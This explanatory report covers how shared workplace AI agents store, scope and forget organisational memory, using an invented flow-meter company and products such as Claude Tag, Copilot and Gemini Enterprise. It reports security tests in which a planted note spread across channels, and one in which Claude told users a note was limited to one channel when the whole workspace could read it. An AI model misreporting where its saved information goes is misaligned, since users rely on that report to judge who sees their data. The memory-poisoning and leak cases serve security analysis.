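# Organisational memory for shared AI agents: what to keep, what to forget and how it leaks

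## How a shared AI agent remembers

A shared agent is an AI assistant that serves many people in one organisation and can carry information from one conversation to another. Employees usually reach it through the chat software they already use, by mentioning it in a channel or messaging it privately, and it answers questions, drafts documents and does small jobs. Much of its usefulness depends on what it retains. If a team settled on a supplier in March, nobody should have to explain the decision again in June. But it also receives messages about grievances, salaries and illnesses, so its designers have to choose what it keeps, for how long and for whose benefit. They also have to build the memory themselves, because the language model at the centre of the agent retains nothing.

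Once training ends, a language model is a fixed function from input text to output text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that any information newer than the training has to come from the input. OpenAI's developer documentation calls each request to its models "independent and stateless". Even within a single conversation, a chatbot can respond sensibly to a fifth message only because software sends the first four again with it, and OpenAI bills those earlier messages as input at every turn. The context window limits how many tokens (word fragments) one request can hold, counting the input, the reply and any reasoning in between.

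*Repository memory*, a set of UT Austin course slides, shows what happens when nobody saves the lesson from a session. On Monday a developer and a coding agent lose forty minutes to a faulty file path that stops students on Windows from building their course materials. On Wednesday the developer opens a new session, requests a similar change, and gets the same faulty line.

Memory, then, is software around the model that saves text and later puts some of it back into the input. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this as a loop. Leaving out Du's terms for goals and feedback, the agent's action at step t is

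a(t) = π(x(t), R(M(t), x(t)))

where π is the model, x(t) the new message, and R a reading function that picks something out of the store M(t). Afterwards

M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t), a(t))

where U writes to the store and tidies it. Each reply can feed the store that shapes the next reply, so one bad entry may do damage for a long time.

### An invented company

Take an invented company, Brackwater Instruments, which makes flow meters and has 300 employees and one shared agent.

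Every employee can read the company's #engineering channel. On 3 February Ruth Adler, who runs the firmware team, writes there that release builds must use version 11 of the compiler, because version 12 corrupts the calibration tables.

The private #heron channel has six members, including the finance director, Colm Brady. They are planning to buy Lindholm Sensors, one of Brackwater's suppliers, and hope to sign in late April.

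On 10 February Tomasz Wilk, a firmware engineer, sends the agent a direct message saying he will be on medical leave for eight weeks from 2 March, for back surgery. He wants help with a handover plan. His manager, Ruth, knows the dates but not the reason.

### The life of a memory entry

A memory entry is a note, an extracted fact, a summary or a saved conversation stored for the agent to read later. Some systems write an entry for every message. Others have a model read each conversation and extract whatever seems likely to stay relevant, or let the agent take notes as it works. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the agent take notes. The model issues a command such as "create", with a file name and some text, and the customer's application carries it out.

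The information recorded alongside the entry's content becomes important later. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list eight fields for a complete record, including scope (where and for whom the agent may use it) and provenance (who or what it came from). They find that most systems represent only the content explicitly. At Brackwater, the entry would then read "Tomasz Wilk away 2 March to 27 April", exactly as if Tomasz had announced it to the whole company.

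The entry is then stored in a file, a database or a search index. With Anthropic's tool, the customer's application, not the model, controls who else can read it. The model requests a path that begins with /memories, and a few lines of the application's code map that path to a separate directory for each employee or to one store for everybody. This determines whether the entry is private memory, usable only for one person or closed group, or shared memory, usable for everyone in the organisation.

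When a new message arrives, the software has to choose which entries to place in the model's input, a step called retrieval. Anthropic's search over a user's past chats is a retrieval system. A common method converts every entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then fetches the entries nearest to the question. Similarity is only a rough guide to relevance. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and needs a crash log from two sessions ago, which may not be the closest match in meaning. Similarity also has nothing to do with permission, so Tomasz's message is an excellent match for "who is free in March?" no matter who asks.

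The alternative is long-context prompting, which gives the model the whole history instead of a selection. This avoids losing information during selection, but each call costs more as the history grows, the context window eventually fills, and models tend to underuse material in the middle of a long input. Each approach has outperformed the other in some tests. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found that models with the full history, GPT-5-mini in particular, recalled more than a store of extracted facts on most of its benchmarks. Du cites a test of linked tasks spread over several sessions in which replacing an active memory system with long context alone cut completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. The most likely explanation is that answering questions about the past and continuing earlier work are different tasks. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning to Remember* that neither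 a retriever nor a long window is reliable memory by itself, because somebody still has to decide what to store, correct and delete.

Next, the agent uses the entry. This can be hard to see, because an entry may shape a reply without appearing in it. If the agent keeps proposing people other than Tomasz for the March firmware release, an alert colleague will wonder what is going on with him.

Suppose that in May the compiler's maker fixes the fault and Ruth announces that version 12 is safe. Her message should replace the February entry as the current one. Ding and colleagues find that systems usually treat this as a local edit, so a derived entry (one the system made from earlier material), such as a summary from March, may go on recommending version 11.

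Derived entries also complicate deletion. The Agentic AI Foundation's overview *Agent memory* warns that deleting a conversation does not delete what the system has already copied from it into profiles, summaries, caches or shared stores. Researchers have studied forgetting and rollback much less than retrieval. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' count, 269 deal with retrieval, 66 deal with forgetting, and only 27 offer any way to roll back the effects of a bad entry.

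### Transcripts, facts and summaries

Raw chat history is the most faithful record to store. It includes the wording, speaker and date of each message, along with the jokes and false starts.

Extracted facts are far smaller than full histories. In *Beyond the Context Window*, the histories averaged 101,601 tokens, and the fact store replaced them with 2,909, about one thirty-fifth as many. The paper estimates that the fact store becomes cheaper after roughly ten interactions. The loss of accuracy was smaller on a benchmark about stable personal attributes such as preferences and habits, which are easy to record as single facts. Reasons and exceptions are presumably harder to record this way. For example, a short entry can hold "Use version 11" but may leave out the calibration fault that was the reason for it.

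Summaries lose detail less predictably, particularly when a system summarises its own summaries. Du gives a hypothetical example of an agent that handles 50 interactions a day and condenses its history several times in a week. A rare but important instruction from the first day, never to call the production database directly, may well be gone by the third pass. AAIF notes that a mistaken conclusion can also remain after the material that would have exposed it is gone. Some experimental evidence supports keeping the originals. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) let agents working through a stream of puzzles choose whether to retain, delete or merge their records. They mostly retained them, and did better than agents that had to merge. This evidence is suggestive at best, because solving puzzles is quite different from office chat.

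Summaries pose an extra risk for a shared agent because they can combine sources with different scopes. A weekly digest of the firmware team's problems might draw on both #engineering and Tomasz's direct message, so it has no obvious scope of its own. The safe rule is to give a derived entry the narrowest scope among its sources, but a system can do that only if it recorded those scopes when it wrote the entries.

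### Knowledge in the weights

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own documents. The knowledge is then stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and no single weight corresponds to any one fact.

That makes it hard to reserve a fact for some readers. *Position*, a Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), argues that a company should give a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every sensitive document in its training set. According to the paper, output filters are no substitute, because they cannot detect whether an answer derives from a document that the reader may not see. Under this rule, if Brackwater trained a model on all its messages, nobody could use it, because only Tomasz has access to his direct message and he is not in #heron. The paper proposes finding sets of documents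 and people in which every person may read every document, and Microsoft offers a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product. This approach works best for material that was already widely readable.

It is hard for one model to hold everything and keep the parts separate. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it nearly impossible to divide privileged knowledge cleanly from general ability without degrading the model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) partly avoids this problem by leaving the main model unchanged and training a small set of add-on weights for each level of access, which a request can reach only with the right key. This is workable for a handful of levels, but a company where every direct message has its own audience would need a great many sets.

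Erasure is harder still. The clean method is to retrain the model without the data, which is very expensive. "Unlearning" methods try to approximate that result by adjusting the existing weights. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested several on Yi-6B, a small open model. One method lowered accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single round of training on the same text brought it back to about 77%. An attacker would need that text to restore the knowledge so quickly, but training on other data also restored it, more slowly, which suggests that much of it was never removed.

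*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) scored eleven unlearning methods on whether the model forgets the data, whether it keeps its other knowledge, whether outsiders can detect the removal, and whether the provider can show evidence of it. None passed all four tests. The paper's own method does better, but it drafts answers with the original model, which learned the data, and rejects drafts that reveal the removed material, so the data is still in the system. These experiments used models of at most eight billion parameters, and Bhatt and colleagues cite evidence that larger models memorise more. Storing text in a database doesn't guarantee clean deletion either, but an administrator can at least find the row.

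### One memory, many principals

A principal is a person whose requests the agent serves and whose permissions it must respect. Recalling the right fact is enough when an agent has one principal, but with 300 the agent can also fail by telling that fact to the wrong person. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents with shared memory, describes an assistant that correctly recalls a diagnosis but discloses it to a family member who has no right to it.

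Suppose an engineer asks in #engineering whether to sign a two-year contract with Lindholm Sensors, and the agent has read #heron. The answer "Wait until May" would be true, relevant and worth money to the company, but it would also hint at the acquisition to every employee. Refusing to discuss Lindholm might do the same. The agent has to answer as if it had never seen #heron, even though it is built to help people using what it knows.

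Now suppose Colm Brady asks the question in the same channel. He is entitled to the answer, but his colleagues there are not. The agent has to consider its audience, meaning everyone who will see the reply, not just the person who asked.

Tomasz's leave is less clear-cut. His colleagues need to know that he is away in March, and Ruth could reasonably tell them, but they do not need to know about his back. Both facts are in the same sentence of his message, so a single label on the whole message would be wrong for one of them. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing is proper when it follows the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. Those norms are rarely written down, so software needs some other basis for deciding what to share.

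### Organisational memory before AI

James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson's 1991 article *Organizational Memory* named five places where a company keeps its knowledge: individuals, its culture, its procedures for turning inputs into outputs, its structure of roles, and the physical layout of the workplace. It added a sixth outside the company, in archives such as those of former employees and regulators. On this account, much of what a firm knows is in people's heads and habits rather than in written records. A shared agent moves some of that knowledge into text. When people keep knowledge in their heads, they also decide when to share it, usually without thinking. Someone who had heard about a colleague's surgery would know not to mention it in a meeting, but a transcript of the conversation can record the surgery without any sign that it should be kept private.

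Work on organisational forgetting mostly treated loss as the danger. In a 1990 paper on American shipyards of the Second World War, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that the yards lost most of what they learned from production within a year. Peter Thompson re-examined the shipbuilding records in 2007 and found a much slower loss. Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips, who studied hotels in Cuba, argued in 2004 that some forgetting is deliberate and useful, as when a firm has to drop an old routine before a new one can take hold. With a shared agent, loss is no longer the default, because a company now keeps everything unless it builds a way to forget.

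Designers mainly use four memory arrangements. In the first, the agent keeps separate notes for each channel and for the workspace as a whole, so that what it learns in one channel stays there. The second gives each employee a personal memory and lets the agent search company records with that employee's own permissions. The third keeps the full record and relies on the model to decide, for each request, who may receive what. The fourth puts everything in one shared store and has software check access rules before any entry reaches the model.

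## Notes kept by channel and workspace

The first arrangement ties each note to the channel where the conversation took place. The agent keeps one short file for #engineering and another for #heron. When somebody asks it a question, it reads the file for the channel they asked in.

The main advantage of this design is that employees already understand the boundary. Members of #heron can see who else is in the channel, and they write with those people in mind. If the agent uses what it learned there only in replies posted there, the information reaches more or less the same group that heard it the first time. When Colm Brady asks about the Lindholm contract in #engineering, the #heron notes are not in the agent's input, so it doesn't have to weigh his right to know against the presence of his colleagues, and no rewording of the question can extract the notes.

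Everyone in a channel benefits from what any member has explained there. After Ruth Adler warns about the compiler once, the agent can apply her warning for an engineer who joins in April and never saw the message. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced a product built largely on this idea, with one agent per channel that anyone there can direct without briefing it from scratch.

The notes are also short enough for a person to read. An employee can ask for the whole list, find any errors and tell the agent to correct them, which would be impractical with months of chat history.

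### Claude Tag's rules and their revision

Claude Tag puts Anthropic's model Claude into a company's Slack workspace, the set of channels and direct messages that its employees share. Anthropic began offering it to business customers on 23 June 2026 and in December still described it as a public beta whose behaviour might change.

An employee can ask Claude to save a note ("remember for this channel: reports go out as tables"), or Claude can write one unprompted, for instance when people in the channel reach a decision. Claude can also reread transcripts of its earlier sessions in the channel, but it can't search their full text, so the employee has to name a period or a topic. Anthropic advises customers to save short, stable facts, because long entries crowd out everything else, and to put longer instructions in a document that Claude can open.

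Between July and October 2026, Anthropic changed the rules for reading and saving notes. The July column below is based on Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, and the October column on a later version of the same page.

| Where Claude is working | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel | Reads a workspace store that pools notes from all public channels. Saves to that store. | Reads the channel's own notes and the workspace notes. Can save to either. |
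| Private channel | Reads the channel's own notes and the workspace store. Saves only to its own notes. | Reads the channel's own notes and the workspace notes. Saves only to its own notes. |
| One-to-one direct message | Stays separate from the channels. | Keeps separate notes for each conversation. |

The rule for private channels hardly changed. While working in #heron, Claude can read the company's general notes but can't add to them. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalised the same one-way pattern for military computers in the 1970s. In their model, users may read material below their own clearance but may not write secrets to a lower level.

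The October rules changed a good deal for public channels. In July, if Claude had saved Ruth's compiler warning in #engineering, someone drafting a customer notice in a public #support channel would have benefited from it too. Now Claude has to decide, when it writes the note, whether the warning concerns #engineering or all of Brackwater. If it chooses #engineering, the note doesn't reach #support. Someone there can still find Ruth's message because Anthropic by default lets Claude search public channels by keyword, including those it hasn't joined. The revision therefore affects what Claude brings up on its own much more than what employees can find out. It probably also makes Claude less likely to apply one team's habits to another team's work.

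The October rules are closer to Anthropic's launch promise to customers that an agent set up for sales wouldn't pass its memories to one set up for engineering. Under the July rules, that was true only if the sales channel was private.

Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* describes tests in the firm's own Slack workspace under the July rules, when the product used the model Opus 4.8. The testers saved a harmless made-up fact in one public channel. A different user, who had never joined that channel, received the fact word for word in another public channel, with a link to the original message. The same fact saved in a private channel did not appear in a public one. A non-member who asked for a summary of a private channel got nothing, and Claude refused even a member who asked from outside the channel and supplied the channel's internal ID.

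Hands-on probes like these can show that a leak is possible, but not how often leaks happen. Still, the boundary around private channels held. It was more worrying that when Claude saved the public note, it described the note as available "in this channel", although the whole workspace could access it. That is a serious fault in a design whose main advantage is that people know who their audience is.

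### Opening the acquisition channel

Suppose Brackwater signs in late April, and the next morning Colm opens #heron to all staff so that the engineers can plan the merger there. By then Claude's notes for the channel include the name of Lindholm's lawyer, the order in which the two firms will combine their systems, the most Brackwater would have paid, and the names of two Lindholm managers Brackwater plans to dismiss.

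Under the July rules, new sessions in the channel stop reading those notes and use the workspace store instead. An engineer who asks what Claude remembers learns nothing about the price or the managers, but somebody has to tell Claude the lawyer's name and the merger plan again. The rules don't hide the conversation the notes came from. When a channel becomes public, Slack makes its old messages public too, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, a session can read the channel's history.

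The notes stay in use under the October rules. Claude still has the merger plan, the price and the two names. Any employee can ask what it remembers about the channel and get a list of details that would otherwise take an afternoon of scrolling to find. Claude can also save workspace notes from the channel now that it is public, and Anthropic's published rules don't stop an old detail from ending up in one. Colm should ask for the list before he opens the channel and have Claude forget the damaging lines. But the old messages would still be there, so he would do better to leave #heron private and start a new channel for the merger.

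The October rules do better when a public channel becomes private. Suppose the purchasing staff discussed Lindholm's finances in a public channel and then made it private. Under the July rules, the channel's notes were in the workspace store, and the August version of Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* confirms that such notes stay readable from other channels. Under the October rules, the channel's own notes become private with it. Only notes that Claude had marked for the whole workspace remain shared, and an Owner, the top role in the company's Claude account, can delete those.

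Suppose Petra Novak, one of the six members, who runs purchasing, leaves #heron in March, while it is still private. Neither version of the rules removes any of Claude's notes. Claude doesn't organise channel notes by person, so it keeps using what it learned from her to help the other five. She can no longer ask about the channel from inside, and if Claude behaves as it did in Pluto Security's tests, asking from elsewhere won't work either. If she leaves in May instead, after the channel has become public, her access doesn't change, because any employee can enter a public channel and ask.

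If an employee leaves Brackwater and the company deactivates her Slack account, her direct messages with Claude and the notes from them stay in storage until the company disconnects the workspace. Archiving a channel doesn't delete anything. Deleting a channel deletes its notes, but not any workspace notes that came from it.

Petra's replacement is a harder case than Petra, because whoever joins #heron in her place can use every note since February, including any notes about themselves. The people who wrote the original messages knew who was in the channel at the time, but not who would join later.

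### Who can view, edit and delete the notes

Anyone in a channel can read, add to and correct its notes by asking Claude. Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* lists writing channel memory among the things any member may do. By default, anyone in the Slack workspace can use Claude, even without a Claude account, though a company can restrict access. Claude does not operate in channels shared with other companies. It operates in channels that include guests only if the company allows it.

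Some people can also reach the notes through the settings pages. In July an Admin could view the memory files, but only an Owner could edit or delete them. The October version mentions only Owners, who can do all three. Anthropic's help page *What is Claude Tag?* more loosely gives these powers to "admins", but in December Anthropic again reserved deletion in the settings for Owners. At Brackwater the Owner is likely to be somebody in IT, who could then read the #heron notes without being one of the channel's six members, so Colm wouldn't see their name on the member list.

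When someone tells Claude to forget a note, Claude no longer reads it, but according to the August documentation Anthropic keeps earlier versions of the file until the company deletes all the data for that channel or workspace. By December Anthropic had added a setting that automatically deletes inactive sessions after 30 days or more, but it doesn't delete notes, which stay until somebody removes them.

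### Scoping by conversation type or by agent

Runbear, which supplies agents for Slack, Microsoft Teams and Discord, draws the boundary differently. Runbear's *Memory* describes two kinds of entry for most of the company's agents: shared entries, which help every user, and personal ones, which belong to a single user. The type of conversation determines which kind the agent writes. Slack direct messages and ordinary messages in private channels produce personal entries. Mentioning the agent with an @ produces a shared entry, even in a private channel.

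Runbear limits the damage by extracting only facts about where things are, such as which repository holds the design system, and leaving out opinions and personal data. But "the Lindholm due-diligence files are in the Heron folder" is that sort of fact. If Colm included it in an @mention in #heron, the agent could later use it for anybody at Brackwater. If he posted it there without the mention, it would become his personal entry, and the other five members would not benefit. In neither case would the fact be shared with just the members of #heron. The rules also vary with the underlying software, and Runbear's "classic" agents don't distinguish between personal and shared memory.

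Kindo, an AI platform for businesses, ties shared memory to the agent. Kindo's *Memory* describes two kinds of memory that never mix. A person's chats with a model use that person's private memory, while conversations with an agent use a memory shared by everyone who uses that agent. Because the agent can reveal to one employee what another told it, agent memory stays off until both the organisation's administrator and the agent's author agree to it. The chat menu shows when it is on.

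Kindo's rule is the easiest of the three to explain, and its consent step makes someone think about the consequences in advance. It works well for an agent with one job, such as answering questions about expenses, but is poorly suited to Brackwater's single general-purpose agent. With agent memory on, notes about the acquisition, the compiler and Tomasz Wilk's back surgery would all go into one pool. To keep the acquisition separate, the company would have to build another agent for the deal team and control who could use it, in effect recreating #heron by hand.

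Claude Tag's channels fit existing groups more closely, but separating notes by channel can also keep out information the group needs. Tomasz told Claude about his leave in a direct message, so Claude's notes in #engineering don't include his surgery or the dates. If Ruth asks there who is free in March, Claude may suggest Tomasz unless he or Ruth has already posted the dates in the channel.

### Slack's case for public channels

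If memory follows the channel, a company can make its agent more useful by holding more conversations in public channels. Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's chief product officer, recommends this in Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*. Slack has long advised customers to make channels public unless they have a specific reason not to. It hoped that conversation would build up into knowledge, but DeLanghe admits that this mostly failed. Slack's early research found that the conversations went unused and people kept repeating themselves, because nobody could read everything. An agent can read it all, but on this argument, every decision that employees make in a private channel or a direct message is in a "blind spot" for the agents that could have used it.

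This argument is persuasive for routine work. Most of what the firmware team discusses is harmless and of little interest to outsiders, and a new engineer benefits greatly from being able to ask why the team made a choice two years ago. But the evidence is one executive's experience, and both Slack and Anthropic sell products that work better when customers talk openly.

DeLanghe also thinks that once access to truly sensitive material is restricted, people move to direct messages mainly because they dislike others seeing their unfinished work. An agent that takes notes could make that worse. Someone who shares a half-formed idea in a channel of 40 people can normally expect the others to forget it. If Claude may write it down and mention it to a stranger months later, some people will stop sharing ideas there, and the company's agent will have less to learn from.

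Some knowledge will stay private whatever the company's culture. Suppose the engineers checking Lindholm's products for #heron discover that its pressure sensors drift above 60°C, while a team in #engineering is designing a meter around those sensors. By design, Claude can't pass the warning to #engineering, since it might expose the deal, but Brackwater could lose months of work as a result. Somebody in #heron has to notice the problem and find a way to raise it, such as asking #engineering to run a routine heat test.

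### Objections and the data that would test them

The objection about changing membership is valid but fairly weak for private channels. A new member of a private Slack channel can already scroll back through its messages, so the notes make old material easier to find but reveal little that the member couldn't already read. The objection is stronger when a company opens a whole channel at once.

The more serious problem is the influence of public channels on everyone else. Suppose an engineer writes in #engineering that "releases slip two weeks in August", meaning firmware releases, and Claude saves this as a workspace note. Claude will then read the note in every channel, including #heron, where the finance director is planning announcements and doesn't know where the note came from. Kenneth Biba pointed out in 1977 that rules like Bell and LaPadula's keep secrets from flowing down to less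 secret levels but let unreliable information flow up. A deliberate falsehood could spread the same way, since in Pluto Security's tests Claude volunteered a planted fact when answering a later question that hadn't mentioned it.

The October rules reduce this exposure because fewer notes leave their channel. However, since August, Claude has consulted its memory and the wider conversation when deciding whether to speak without being asked, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026). A bad note can therefore prompt an interruption as well as spoil an answer. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag* advises companies to review the stored notes periodically. A company could also have a named person check each new workspace note, which would be little work if there are only a few a week.

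Usage data could settle much of this. Anthropic reported at launch that an internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code, but that figure measures adoption and doesn't isolate the effect of memory. A log of which notes Claude loaded for each reply, and where they came from, would be more useful. A company could then count how often a workspace note helped people outside its original channel and how often those people had to correct it. A high rate of corrections would be a reason to keep more notes in their original channels.

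To measure the membership problem, reviewers could search the log for replies that relied on notes written before the asker joined the channel. Most such notes are harmless, so the count alone would overstate the problem, and somebody would need to show a sample to the original speakers and ask whether they minded. To estimate how much useful information stays in private channels, reviewers with access to both private and public channels could compare private notes with questions that went unanswered in public. That comparison would find the case of the drifting sensors.

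A company could also measure whether note-taking drives people into direct messages by introducing the agent to different departments at different times and comparing how much of their conversation stays public. Anthropic could compare how often employees had to repeat themselves, and how often Claude applied the wrong team's convention, before and after it changed its own rules. That comparison would need care, because the August change to when Claude speaks fell in the same period.

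## Personal memory for each employee, with search over company records

In the second arrangement, each employee's assistant remembers details for that employee alone, such as their preferred writing style or the state of a half-finished report. There are no shared notes, so the assistant finds company information by searching the original messages and files that the employee could open themselves.

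The argument for this design is that a company already records its decisions in messages and documents, and Slack and the file server already keep lists of who may read each one. A shared memory store would copy some of that material, and somebody would have to give every entry a scope, replace it when the facts changed and delete it when the original was deleted. Without a shared copy, most of that work disappears. A summary that mixes several sources also causes less trouble, because it belongs to the person who asked for it, and that person could read all of them.

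At Brackwater, an engineer who joins in April and asks which compiler to use gets Ruth Adler's message, with her name, the date and the reason. If the engineer asks about the Lindholm contract, the search skips #heron because she isn't a member, so the model doesn't receive that channel's messages and can't reveal them to her. Colm Brady can ask the same question privately and get the #heron messages. Information about Tomasz Wilk's surgery stays in his own conversations, which his colleagues' searches don't cover. Like channel notes, though, this design can't get the warning about Lindholm's sensors from #heron to the engineers who need it.

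### How a search follows the asker's permissions

When the new engineer types her question, the software first identifies her. Companies usually have an identity provider, a service employees use to sign in to their other software. Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for businesses, uses it to identify the searcher and determine which documents she may receive, according to Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider*.

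The model then turns her question into a search, perhaps for "compiler release build". Let A(d) be the people and groups allowed to read document d, and G(u) the user u together with every group she belongs to. The search may return only documents from the set

D(u) = { d : A(d) ∩ G(u) ≠ ∅ }

that is, documents whose list of readers includes her or one of her groups. All employees may read Ruth's warning, so it qualifies. The #heron messages have six readers and she isn't one of them. The software puts the best matches from D(u) into the model's input, and the model writes an answer, preferably with links. Because the filter runs first, the model never reads anything from #heron.

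There are two common ways to apply the filter. In a live search, the assistant sends the query to Slack or Google Drive with the engineer's credentials, and that service applies its own access rules. The alternative is an index, a searchable copy of the company's text in which each item has a list of who may read it. Microsoft's developer service Azure AI Search can check these lists, and it requires both the application and the user to have access.

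Either way, the search has to run with the permissions of the employee who asked. Many programs fetch data through a service account, which belongs to the software and may have much wider access than any one employee. A test user was able to read a whole database table through Google's assistant, and a reply in the forum thread *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions* attributes this to the use of a service account. Google provides per-user filtering for such sources, but customers have to set it up, according to Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources*.

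### Changes and deletions at the source

With live search, a change to access or records takes effect at the next request. If Petra Novak leaves #heron in March, her next search excludes that channel. If Colm deletes the message with Brackwater's top price, nobody's search can return it, and he doesn't have to look for notes made from it.

An index is slower to reflect changes in permissions. Until this autumn, OpenAI offered one for Microsoft Teams that copied messages along with membership lists. OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT* warned that permission changes took effect only after the next refresh, so someone in Petra's position could have kept finding messages until then. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, the company disabled individual users' synced connections on 14 August 2026 and began deleting the copied data, then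 retired the administrators' version by 16 October. Google is making a similar change for some databases. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* announced a preview in October of queries that use each user's credentials and run where the data is stored, without copying it.

With live search, the assistant depends on each service's own search engine. ChatGPT can search Slack by keyword on every Slack plan, but by meaning only on some of the more expensive ones, according to OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*. On a cheaper plan, an engineer who asks about "the toolchain" could miss Ruth's message about "the compiler".

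Personal memory still makes some copies. itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, describes a feature that summarises a user's emails, chats and meeting transcripts into a memory private to that user. If Petra's assistant had done this, she might keep a summary of the acquisition after losing access to the channel. The risk is limited, because she would remember the acquisition anyway and only people who could once read the source would have such copies.

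### What the three products remember

The table compares personal memory in the three main products. It draws on Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*, Microsoft's answers to administrators' questions, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* and *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*.

| | Gemini Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise |
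|---|---|---|---|
| What memory draws on | Saved facts, past chats, a profile, and connected email, calendars and documents | Saved facts, past chats, custom instructions, and summaries of emails, chats and meetings | Saved facts, past chats, custom instructions and, on some plans, files and connected apps |
| On by default? | Yes | Yes | Varies with the plan and workspace. A newer version, "improved memory", starts off in healthcare and regulated workspaces. |
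| What administrators control | Can turn memory off for everyone and choose which sources employees may connect | Can turn memory off for some or all employees, and can search, export and delete memories | Business owners can turn memory off for the workspace. Enterprise administrators can set it by role. |

"Personal" here means private from colleagues but not from the employer. Copilot keeps memories in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, where administrators can find most of them with the tools they use for legal searches. Administrators can't restrict what kinds of information Copilot saves, its memory actions aren't recorded in the audit log, and the company's retention rules don't apply to the memories. If Tomasz mentioned his surgery to Copilot, Brackwater's IT department couldn't stop Copilot from saving it but could read it afterwards. These details come from a May 2026 version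 of the documentation, when the feature was still in preview. Microsoft (2025) later moved the general release of memory based on past chats to September and October 2026.

Turning memory off has different effects in different products. In Copilot, it stops the assistant from using saved memories but leaves them in storage. In ChatGPT Business, turning memory off for the whole workspace, which the owner can do, deletes every member's saved memories. Employees using Gemini Enterprise can't turn the core feature off, but they can delete saved memories, stop the assistant from using them and disconnect the sources that feed it. An employee who merges a personal account into a company's ChatGPT Business workspace also transfers that account's conversations and memories, and can't undo the merge.

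None of these memories passes to colleagues. OpenAI states that members of a Business workspace can't share theirs. Glean, whose main product is workplace search, made the same choice, according to its *Configure memory settings*.

Company knowledge comes from search rather than personal memory. In April 2026, Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* announced a system that lets Gemini search a customer's Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive and answer only from what the user already has permission to view. Each source is on by default, and an administrator can turn any of them off for the whole company or one department. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a similar search across connected apps. ChatGPT Business enables these apps by default, while new Enterprise workspaces start with a smaller selection.

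### Questions asked in front of colleagues

All this works best in a private chat. If Colm asks about Lindholm in #engineering, an assistant that searches with his permissions could draw on the #heron messages for its answer, which everyone in the channel would see.

Google lets Colm decide whether to share an answer. Since September 2026, employees have been able to mention Gemini Enterprise in a Slack channel, but only the person who asked sees the reply, and they can then share it. Relying on that person's judgement is sensible, though a hurried finance director may click "share" without noticing what the answer reveals.

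OpenAI gave @ChatGPT, launched on 29 September 2026, its own access. *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* explains that the assistant runs through a service account that doesn't inherit the asker's access to files or private channels. At launch it had no memory, so it couldn't remind anyone of anything. It may ask to use someone's personal apps for a particular request, and Colm's question would be safe unless he approved that. But the administrator has to choose the service account's permissions carefully, because its replies may reach people who couldn't open the underlying documents.

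### Files that everyone could already open

Existing permissions are often far too wide. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) discusses a sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals, and Copilot draws on a restructuring plan to tell her that her job ends in February. The sketch is fictional, but real leaks can happen this way. Copilot shows people only what they have permission to view, but many employees can view much more than anyone intended, through public links, sites open to the whole company and groups whose access nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

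Evidence of actual harm is thinner. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told Fortune that his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had access. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, and his remark doesn't establish how common the problem is. A different failure is better documented. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential, despite policies meant to prevent it. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the error didn't by itself expose a colleague's secrets, but it is a reason not to rely on confidentiality labels alone.

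Bargury's explanation of the risk is more persuasive than his count. Companies have long relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, but an agent can search with little effort from the person asking. Suppose that in 2023 someone in Brackwater's finance department saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, and nobody came across it for three years. Then an engineer asks the assistant what the company usually pays a senior developer, and it answers with four colleagues' salaries.

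Defenders of the design can reply that the spreadsheet was already exposed to anyone determined to find it, and that correcting the folder's permissions protects it from every search tool at once. Microsoft publishes a plan for this kind of clean-up. Meanwhile, a company can narrow the search. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists ways to block whole shared drives or SharePoint sites and to exclude SharePoint files with chosen sensitivity labels. But OpenAI's setting for Google Drive can't exclude a single folder, so Brackwater would have to block the entire finance drive. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* explains that even after a source is turned off in Workspace Intelligence, Gemini can still consult a particular file from it if the user refers to that file.

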